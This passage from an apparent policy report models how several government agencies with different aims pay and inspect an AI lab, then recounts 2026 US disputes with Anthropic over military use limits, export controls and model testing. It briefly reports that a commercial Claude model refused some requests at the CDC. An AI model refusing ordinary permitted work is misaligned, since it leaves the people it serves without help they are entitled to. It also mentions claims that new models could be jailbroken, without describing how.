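So far every principal has wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that a defense agency gains 1 from each unit of work on the model's capabilities and a civilian agency gains 1 from each unit of safety testing. Neither gains anything from the other's task, but each can see the results of both tasks. Assume for now that work on one task doesn't make the other harder.

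The equation for αᵢ applies to each task separately. On capability work, the defense agency pays 1 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75 per unit. The civilian agency gets no benefit from this work, so its rate is 0 − 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.25, a penalty on the lab. The lab keeps 0.50 per unit, but would have received 0.67 if the two agencies had acted together. The same happens with safety testing, except that the defense agency imposes the penalty.

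An agency can gain by penalising work that does it no harm, because the penalty works like insurance for the lab. When the capability results are good, the lab earns a lot from the defense agency and hands some of it to the civilian agency. When they are bad, it owes the civilian agency less. This steadies the lab's income, so it will accept a smaller fixed fee from the civilian agency, which does not mind that the lab now does less capability work. As Bentz points out, the principals in effect pay each other through the agent.

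The agencies have another reason to impose penalties if the tasks compete for the same researchers and chips, because discouraging capability work then frees people for safety testing. Suppose a unit of work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other task half as much as it raises the cost of further work on the same task. The penalty then grows to 0.30, and the lab keeps only 0.40 per unit.

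The result changes if each agency can observe only its own task, because neither can then penalise work on the other's. This table shows the total pay rate on each task, with r·c·σ² = 0.5 as before.

| | Agencies act together | Separate, both see both tasks | Separate, each sees only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks do not compete | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Tasks compete | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

When the tasks compete for the lab's staff and each agency sees only its own task's results, the agencies bid against each other, and the pay rate rises above what they would have chosen together. Sharing all the results ends the bidding, but it also lets each agency discourage the other's work. Officials who want agencies to share everything they learn about a lab should therefore ask what each agency will do with the information. In practice, a defense agency is unlikely to fine a lab for safety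 testing, but it might complain about delays or favour a rival that tests less.

Safety is probably harder to measure than capability, which the defense agency can check against a benchmark. Suppose r·c·σ² is 0.05 for capability and 0.5 for safety. If the tasks do not compete and both agencies see both results, the lab's rate is 0.91 for capability and 0.50 for safety. The lab then works nearly twice as hard on capability, although the government as a whole values the tasks equally. If the tasks compete, the stronger reward for capability also pulls staff away from safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in *Multitask principal–agent analyses* that this diversion can be bad enough to make a flat wage, with no bonuses, the best contract.

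Contingent monitoring, which *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes, may make the tasks support each other. Under this scheme, the inspection of one task depends on the outcome of another. For example, a good capability result might trigger a close inspection of the lab's safety work, with a large bonus if that is good too. The lab then has little reason to improve one without the other, and *Principles versus principal* explains that each principal's incentives will also help the other principal. The scheme works only if the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as it grows richer. That may be true of a successful lab, but it can't be determined from the lab's balance sheet.

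### Leaving the inspection to someone else

Principals can lose control even when they agree. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two congressional committees that both want an agency to carry out a project cheaply. The agency knows how difficult the project is, but the committees see only the final bill. Either committee can pay for an audit that may reveal the difficulty, and both learn the result. Gailmard notes that, with some changes, the model could also describe several agencies regulating one firm.

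If an audit succeeds, the two committees get as much effort from the agency as a single well-informed overseer would. Both therefore benefit from an audit, but each would like the other to pay for it. Suppose inspecting a lab costs 10 and the findings are worth 7 to each of two offices. The inspection is worth 14 to the government, but neither office will pay 10 for a benefit of 7. If it cost 5, one of them would go ahead alone. If it cost 20, nobody should do it. In this example, free-riding, in which each overseer leaves the costly work to the rest, is a problem only when the inspection costs between 7 and 14.

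Better inspections can leave the offices worse off. Suppose learning the truth about a lab is worth 10 to each office, and an inspection costs 2.3 and uncovers the truth 60 percent of the time. A second inspection is then worth 2.4 to the office that pays for it, so both offices inspect, and together they have an 84 percent chance of finding the truth. Now suppose a new technique raises each inspection's success rate to 70 percent. A second inspection is then worth only 2.1, so one office drops out, and the chance of finding the truth falls to 70 percent. Even after saving the cost of one inspection, the two offices together are worse off.

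Making oversight a larger part of each committee's job does not solve the problem either. An audit then becomes more valuable to the other committee too, but the committee that conducts it still ignores that benefit. Private rewards, such as credit for exposing waste, give a politician a more reliable reason to inspect because colleagues cannot share them. Gailmard also suggests that party leaders could enforce a division of the work, or that Congress could make audits easier to conduct. He thinks this may be part of why Congress greatly expanded its committees' staff in 1946.

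*Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) reached a nearly opposite result in a model of two regulators and one firm. The firm's manager can work to reduce costs or siphon money out of the project. The regulators can monitor the manager or set a cost target. Monitoring makes siphoning less attractive, so it becomes cheaper to persuade the manager to work honestly. When the regulators act separately, each counts this as an extra benefit of its own monitoring, so they monitor more than they would together. But they also set easier cost targets, and the manager puts less effort into reducing costs.

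The two models differ partly in what a second inspection adds. In Gailmard's, it is only a backup in case the other inspection fails, which may still justify paying for it. In Caro Burnett and Carrasco's, the regulators' monitoring efforts reinforce each other. Two agencies that run the same tests on an AI model are closer to Gailmard's case, and one of them will be tempted to wait for the other's results. If one tests the AI model while the other examines the lab's security, they have less reason to wait. An agency also cannot free-ride on classified findings it never receives, so it may have to repeat the inspection, at the lab's expense as well as its own.

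### What federal executives report

There is less evidence on real governments than there is theory. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) examines whether Congress has more or less influence over an agency when more committees oversee it. It mentions the Department of Homeland Security, which answered to 108 committees and subcommittees even though the 9/11 Commission had recommended a single overseer in each chamber.

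The survey went to 6,690 federal administrators and programme managers during the Congress of 2007–2009. About a third replied at least in part, and 1,926, from 128 agencies and bureaus, finished it. Respondents rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their agency's policy. Subtracting the committees' rating from the White House's gave a score from −4 (total control by Congress) to +4 (total control by the White House). Respondents also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, in bands such as "1–2" and "3–4".

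The White House had more relative influence where more committees were involved. Across agencies, moving up one band in the number of committees was associated with a shift of 0.22 points towards the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The standard error was 0.11, so the true figure could be close to zero. Among executives within the same agency, the shift was about 0.07 points, a tenth of a standard deviation. The smaller estimate is more trustworthy because differences between agencies can't explain it. It implies that going from no committees to nine or more would shift relative influence towards the White House by about half a standard deviation.

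Clinton and colleagues considered whether causation might run in reverse, with more committees getting involved in an agency because the president was already taking control of it. They found little evidence of this. Agencies whose executives reported growing White House involvement did not have more committees overseeing them. Agencies central to President Bush's agenda did have more, but the main estimates already accounted for this.

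Clinton and colleagues were less sure why extra committees weakened Congress. The committees might disagree with each other, or they might agree and still find it hard to act together. In 25 of the 30 agencies with enough data, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency's career executives and at least one was more conservative, so somebody in Congress would probably oppose a change in either direction. But the number of committees, not the spread of their views, predicted the White House's influence. That fits Gailmard's argument that principals can lose control without disagreeing, although Clinton and colleagues called this part of their evidence speculative.

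The survey recorded what executives believed, and those who replied may have differed from those who didn't, though the two groups had similar party registrations. It covered one Congress, in which Democrats faced a Republican president near the end of his second term. It also measured Congress's influence relative to the president's, so it can't show whether agencies with many overseers escaped control altogether. Federal agencies also differ from private labs, which have other customers. The results support the narrower conclusion that a divided overseer loses influence to a more united one. In a dispute over an AI lab, a department that speaks through one secretary may well prevail over several committees and civilian offices that together have more legal power.

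### If the principals coordinate

The simplest remedy would be for the principals to agree on one offer. Bernheim and Whinston describe two arrangements that would achieve the same result without a joint decision. One adds a "principals' principal", who rewards the principals according to the results but does not deal with the agent. The other adds an intermediary, who collects the principals' offers and makes a single offer to the agent.

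Both arrangements require a ban on direct dealing between the principals' principal and the agent. Where there is an intermediary, the ban must also cover the principals. If principals can still approach the agent, payments they promised each other beforehand make no difference, because each can undo them with its own offer. On this reasoning, an agreement between agencies to cooperate over a lab will achieve little if each can still deal with the lab directly. The "when practicable" rule in NSPM-11 is even weaker than such an agreement. The White House is the obvious candidate for the principals' principal, but its own staff would then have to stop negotiating with the labs.

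Partial coordination can be worse than none. In Caro Burnett and Carrasco's main example, two regulators who plan their monitoring together but set payments separately allow more siphoning than a single regulator would. There is less siphoning if they plan their monitoring separately too. A joint inspection team is therefore a doubtful first step if the agencies intend to keep rewarding the lab for different things.

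### If the lab has large private revenue

In the linear model, a lab's wealth doesn't change how it responds to government pay, because its aversion to risk stays the same however wealthy it is. An extra dollar for extra work has the same effect on a lab with billions in other income as on one with none.

But a large company with many customers probably worries less about one uncertain contract, which means a lower r. The number of principals then matters less, and it would not matter at all if r were zero. Several offices could therefore share the lab more easily, if it still wanted the government's business.

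A lab with plenty of private customers may not want a government contract and can refuse one that asks too much, so the government has to offer better terms. Private customers also compete for the lab's staff and chips, and they mostly reward capability. The government's buyers therefore lose leverage as private revenue grows. Its regulators may gain leverage, because a ban or export restriction on the lab's commercial products would then threaten far more income than any federal contract provides. Even a rich lab is likely to be cautious when it could lose that much.

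### If the lab cares about the mission

The model so far leaves out the lab's own values. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) criticises principal-agent theory for the same omission. It argues that nobody pays doctors or software engineers by the piece, because nobody can measure the quality of such complex work. Employers rely on professional standards and pride instead.

Values are easy to add. Suppose the lab's staff get a satisfaction worth m from each unit of effort, whether or not anyone pays for it. Effort becomes (α + m)/c. The principals still choose the same pay rates as before, because the satisfaction adds the same amount to effort at any rate. With c = 1 and the earlier numbers, the lab's effort is:

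| Separate principals | Lab is indifferent (m = 0) | Lab values the work (m = 0.2) | Lab dislikes the work (m = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Going from one principal to four reduces a willing lab's effort by 38 percent and a reluctant lab's by 71 percent. Adding principals weakens the influence of pay but not that of the lab's values, so those values account for more of what the lab does. A government divided among many offices might still get good safety testing from a lab that believes in the work, but it would find it much harder to get the same lab to build a surveillance tool that its staff object to.

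This gives officials a reason to care who runs the lab and what its staff believe, as well as what the contract pays for. Relying on the lab's values is risky, because outsiders can't easily tell a sincere objection from a bargaining position, and those values can change with the lab's leadership. It also means the government gives up some control, even if it likes the results.

### When the lever is a ban

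All these calculations assume that the lab can add up its incentives and settle on a compromise. That works for contract money, where a little more from one agency can make up for a little less from another. But many of the government's strongest powers are all-or-nothing, so a lab that mostly meets a licence condition may still lose its licence.

Gailmard mentions an extreme case in which each principal pays the agent for meeting a target and imposes a ruinous penalty for missing it. His example works because both principals set the same target. If the defense secretary threatens to ban a lab unless it removes a safeguard, and a regulator threatens to block its models unless it keeps the safeguard, the lab cannot satisfy both. It has to give up one line of business, go to court, or decide which official is less likely to carry out the threat. To predict its choice, an analyst should compare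 how much of the lab's income each office can affect, as well as how quickly each office can act and how easily its action can be reversed.

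## How one lab received contradictory orders in 2026

For much of 2026, parts of the US government wanted different things from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit made Pentagon memos and private emails public. This table shows who acted at each step and who else in the government wanted the opposite.

| Date | Who acted | Lever | Who in government wanted the opposite |
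|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pentagon's AI office | Contract worth up to $200 million | Nobody on record |
| January–February 2026 | Defense Secretary Hegseth | "Any lawful use" clause; threat of a ban | Nobody on record |
| February 27 | President Trump | Order to every agency to stop using Anthropic | Some officials at the CIA and elsewhere |
| February 27–March 4 | Hegseth | Supply-chain risk designation | His own negotiator, who was still exchanging drafts |
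| April onwards | NSA | Its own use of the Mythos model | Hegseth, publicly |
| June 12 | Commerce Department | Export licence requirement | NSA staff who relied on Mythos |
| June 30 | Commerce Department | Removal of that requirement | Hegseth, who had welcomed it |
| July | Air Force | Order to contractors to remove Anthropic products | Nobody on record, though the NSA was still using Mythos |
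| August | Air Force | Notice suspending the order | Pentagon headquarters, which called the ban absolute |
| September 2–3 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Public statement only | Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official |

Some of the quotations below use "Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department.

### The contract and the two refusals

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed early history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the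 whole government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human in control. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

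In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them. Pentagon officials later said the company had started with 25 pages of restrictions and ended with two, according to a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

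The company refused to drop the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without oversight, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI could do with Americans' data. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not tell the military where to aim the missiles it makes. At this stage, this was an ordinary dispute between a buyer and a supplier, and no other agency is on record as taking the company's side.

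Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since a designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to buy, while using the Act would treat it as too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), while stressing that Anthropic had been the first leading lab to put its models on the government's classified networks.

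### The ban and the unfinished deal

On the afternoon of February 27, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He declared that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but he also said Anthropic would keep serving his department for up to six months. Taken literally, those instructions conflicted, because the Pentagon received Claude through partner companies' platforms, and a partner that cut off Anthropic at once could not keep supplying Claude.

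Civilian agencies complied quickly. The GSA and the federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and a State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent followed on the Monday. These agencies had little quarrel of their own with Anthropic. Government lawyers stressed only one complaint, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. A president can evidently get many agencies to act together when the order is only to stop using a product.

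Hegseth signed a formal designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 on March 3, and his department issued another under 41 U.S.C. 4713. The first was much narrower than the order he had posted publicly. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A contractor that used Claude to write advertisements for airline passengers was therefore violating Hegseth's posted order but not the designation he signed.

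Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, wrote the risk assessment behind the designation. The assessment described Anthropic as hostile and as an unacceptable threat to national security. Michael also negotiated with the company for the Pentagon. On March 4, the morning after Hegseth signed, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day he announced on social media that there was no active negotiation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

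The district judge inferred that officials wanted to punish the company publicly and might then have made a deal quietly. Someone using Allison's Model I would instead suspect a plan to win better contract terms, but a designation is poor leverage because withdrawing it after signing the contract would suggest that the security finding was never sincere.

The New York Times reported that officials at agencies including the CIA still hoped for a settlement, according to a summary in the technology newsletter Ben's Bites. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes an open letter in which former CIA director Michael Hayden and several retired military leaders protested that Congress had meant the supply chain risk label for use against foreign adversaries.

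### The NSA keeps using Anthropic

On March 26 the district court temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the first designation, but the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave selected organisations that defend important computer systems early access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

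Mythos was hard to give up for the NSA, which both protects military networks and breaks into foreign ones. News outlets reported in April that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together.

The New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the fullest account of the NSA's reasons. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could help break into well-protected networks in countries such as China and Russia. An official who had recently left said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Another said that "panic set in" when officials realised what the Pentagon had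 barred itself from using.

The Defense Department was removing Claude from most of its systems while the NSA, one of its agencies, adopted a newer Anthropic model. Officials described the NSA's use as "experimental". Pentagon leaders did not soften their public position. When a reporter asked Michael in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain favour, he answered, "not at the Department of War". The waivers in NSPM-11, signed on June 5, allowed both the removal of Claude and the NSA's use of the newer model.

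### Commerce's order of June 12

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon, whose chief executive had raised the matter with Bessent, told officials that it could jailbreak the new models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

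Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the is-informed letter described earlier, which required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off all users that evening. The official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

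Hegseth treated the order as vindication. The next day he posted that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". This was untrue, because the phase-out was still under way and the NSA was using Mythos. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* at first believed that the NSA's early version of Mythos would not be affected by the shutdown.

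Later in June, Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts had lost access to the new model, although the agency might still be able to use older versions. A US official cited by The Economist's defense editor said that the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. These accounts rely on unnamed sources and leave the extent of the loss unclear.

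If they are right, the order worked against its own purpose. Commerce wanted the government's networks strengthened before the models returned, but the people who lost access were using Mythos to find holes in those networks. The work seems to have been urgent. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, though an official later said Warner had misunderstood an account of a red-team exercise.

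Commerce allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 a few days before the end of June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards against cyber misuse. Worldwide access resumed on July 1. Bove called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

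Within four months, one department punished Anthropic for placing too many limits on its AI and another punished it for protecting its AI too weakly. Anthropic could in principle satisfy both by giving soldiers a permissive model and the public a guarded one. But the two complaints together give a lab little guidance about how cautious the government wants it to be.

### The Air Force letters

The Pentagon, meanwhile, was slow to pass its removal order down the hierarchy. Hegseth's original six-month period ended on August 27. In early March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave units 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. On April 2 she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense obtained both memos, and its article *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*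 (2026) reports that the April version no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies probably removed the phrase because of the injunction a week earlier.

That correction did not reach everyone. In April, the drone maker General Atomics sent its suppliers a notice, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), that still described Anthropic's products as an unacceptable risk and said the removal order applied to all defense contracts.

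The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21, and it was less than a page long. On July 9, eight days after Commerce had let Anthropic's newest models back on the market, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every Anthropic product in their systems by August 1 and remove them all by September 1. The laboratory chose a date before the Pentagon's deadline to leave time for paperwork. By mid-July, the Air Force had sent many of the largest military contractors letters with the same September 1 date and a warning that all their Pentagon business was at risk.

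Within a month, the Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now, though the instruction could change again depending on the lawsuits. A Pentagon official called the reversal temporary and said the department-wide order to remove Anthropic was absolute. A contractor who read both messages in August could reasonably have either kept its Anthropic software or removed it.

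### Opposite statements in September

On September 2, Lutnick appeared with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. Lutnick told Bloomberg that the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day, Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon and in the defense industry. In FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman said the statements did contradict each other.

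On a narrow reading, both men may have been right, since Lutnick was describing relations after Commerce had settled its own dispute with the company, and Michael was talking about the company's legal status. A district judge had struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 a week earlier, but the one under 41 U.S.C. 4713 remained in force. Civilian agencies were still buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission had placed orders in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it.

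On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the surviving designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By October the FTC was also investigating the company. As of early December 2026, Commerce and the Pentagon have not announced a common position on Anthropic.

### Mission, feuds and poor coordination

No single explanation covers the whole year, and how to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. If offices clash because their jobs differ, their next leaders will clash too. A feud may end when one of the people involved leaves. Poor coordination should be the easiest problem to fix, because an office only has to check with the others before it acts.

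The NSA's use of Mythos is the best evidence that the agencies disagreed because their missions differed. Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept that the military alone decides how to use what it buys, and an exception for Anthropic would weaken that message to every other lab. The NSA wanted the best available tool for finding flaws before China did. Commerce wanted to keep that tool away from foreigners. These aims would conflict even if all the officials liked one another. Most of the evidence for the NSA's view comes from anonymous officials, but it is hard to explain otherwise why the agency kept using a product that its parent department had publicly banned.

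Agencies' missions explain less about the original dispute. On the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited using the models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon was willing to accept limits much like those it had punished Anthropic for keeping. But this comparison relies on Altman's description, and the agreement's wording may matter a great deal. Amodei reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

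There is plenty of evidence of personal hostility. The night before the ban, Michael accused Amodei of having a "God-complex", in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and betrayal, and Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". The New York Times, as summarised by Ben's Bites, attributed the collapse of the talks to strong personalities, mutual dislike and a rival company. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that even Commerce's June order looked like part of a vendetta against Amodei.

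The District Court found that the private emails between Michael and Amodei stayed respectful throughout, and Michael was seeking a deal within a week of the "God-complex" post. The two sides also had a real disagreement about who should set limits on military AI. Personal hostility therefore seems to explain the size and publicity of the punishment better than it explains the disagreement. If the department had merely disliked the terms, it could have cancelled the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

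Shanahan's suspicion about Commerce is harder to support. Lutnick's department cited a security concern, first asked for a voluntary pause, and lifted its order after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards. That looks more like ordinary, if heavy-handed, regulation than a grudge. Still, the earlier feud may have made officials quicker to believe the worst about the company.

Poor coordination best explains how Commerce's order reached the NSA. Nothing in the public record suggests that Commerce wanted to take Mythos away from American red teams. Officials at either agency might have prevented the problem by asking in advance who in the government used the model and under what arrangement. Coordination also failed inside the Pentagon, where each level spent weeks passing on a short instruction and set its own deadline.

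The designation may have had the same problem. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, whose duties include overseeing the NSA, but Michael wrote this one. He said reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for AI assessments. An assessment from the undersecretary might have mentioned the NSA's interest in Anthropic's future models before Hegseth acted, although Mythos was not yet public and Hegseth had already announced his decision.

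The Air Force's reversal doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The "stand by" notice referred to the lawsuits, so the service may have wanted to avoid forcing expensive changes that a judge might soon undo. The New York Times offered a different explanation, that Hegseth was trying to avoid weakening the military while punishing a company whose products the defense industry relied on. If so, one official held both conflicting aims, and merging offices would not have resolved the conflict.

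The president could have settled most of this conflict, but he supported both sides at different times. He ordered the ban in February, and by April his aides were discussing cooperation with Anthropic, so each department could believe it was following his wishes.

### What the contradictions cost

Banning Claude hurt the government partly because the military was relying on it for operations in the war in Iran. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Officials who valued Claude told Axios that Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defense.

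That loss may have been temporary. By August, Pentagon officials said that nearly all the military systems that had run Claude had switched to other leading models, and that the department had put a new Google model into use within four days of its release. Mythos was harder to replace, so the interruption at the NSA was probably more serious than the removal of Claude from office software.

The confusion also hurt contractors. A company may not know that a program it bought from one supplier relies on Claude through another, so even compiling the list the Air Force wanted could take a lot of work. Trade associations told the district court that their members had faced cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships without clear guidance. Contractors that rushed to meet the September deadline may have spent money on changes that the Air Force then said they did not yet need.

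The government also damaged its credibility. Michael's email and the NSA's use of Mythos gave Anthropic evidence that officials did not really believe the company was a saboteur. Other labs could see that the government might call a supplier both a danger and a valued partner within a few months. Shanahan warned that even companies the government then favoured would notice how quickly an official could damage their business.

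The immediate harm to Anthropic was uncertainty among its business customers, more than a hundred of which contacted the company about the ban. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing for relief, and the March injunction stopped the measures before anyone could test the estimate.

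Consumer downloads of Anthropic's products surged after the February refusal, according to Michigan Public. Government lawyers cited the company's growing revenue from April to June as evidence that the designation had not ruined its reputation. The ban may therefore have helped Anthropic with the public while hurting it among government contractors.

Commerce's order did a different kind of damage. Customers with no connection to the government lost access to Anthropic's two newest models for more than two weeks, with almost no warning. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the technology and security industries. The order came as Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, DW reported, so investors had to consider whether the government might issue another.

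Conflicting government signals can hurt a supplier even when some are favorable. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, told FedScoop that companies might avoid it for fear of becoming the administration's next target. A reassuring remark from the commerce secretary does little to offset this fear, because contractors would lose a useful tool by dropping Claude but could lose their Pentagon business by keeping it. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published after the September appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely.

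## How US agencies fought over who tests new models

While the Pentagon and Commerce were acting against Anthropic over models already on the market, officials were arguing over who should test new models before release. An office that tests a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) learns what the model can do before the rest of the government does. The office can then press the lab to delay the release for everyone or for some customers. No law requires labs to submit to these tests, but after Commerce's June order, few would have felt safe refusing.

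### CAISI and the agreements of May 5

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had the earliest claim to testing new models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and it began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. CyberScoop reports that early in the Trump administration, CAISI worked informally with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could hack or help someone build biological or nuclear weapons.

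On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would also give it access to their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails. A few days later the announcement disappeared from CAISI's website. Gold's CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'* traced the deletion to the White House, which told CAISI that the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. A source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* said that CAISI's staff got no explanation, so perhaps only its managers heard the reason. The agreements seem to have survived, because in June *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, still counted all three companies among CAISI's partners,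 along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

CAISI was badly placed to defend its role. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, Burns's former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

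CAISI also had little money. Gold put its staff at roughly 30 and its funding at under $15 million a year, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its funding at $10 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has about three times the staff and eight times the budget, although most of the leading labs are American. The NSA's size is classified, but a budget document that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the agency requesting about $10.8 billion, roughly a thousand times what CAISI gets. Nearly all of that pays for work other than testing AI, so the ratio exaggerates the NSA's advantage. Still, the NSA could find another hundred people to test models much more easily than CAISI could.

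### The rival claims

According to Gold, much of the industry saw CAISI as the natural contact for testing because it had the technical staff and the agreements. Some officials wanted to send the work through the NSA, which already cooperated with CAISI and knows a great deal about breaking into computers. Others replied that only CAISI had suitable staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. For instance, a lab's engineers might need security clearances to learn what the testers had found. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both early access for the spy agencies and a role for Commerce.

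There was a separate quarrel between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who runs a White House office on computer security. Bessent was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model might do to banks. In April, after Anthropic previewed the model, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, urgently called in financial executives to discuss its possible effects on their industry. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly and that the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what. By June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross believed that Treasury had become too involved. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together. The evidence for the quarrel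 comes from anonymous officials, but two news organisations described it in similar terms about a month apart.

### The cancelled signing of May 21

The White House hoped to settle these roles with an executive order, a president's written instruction to agencies. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on the afternoon of May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

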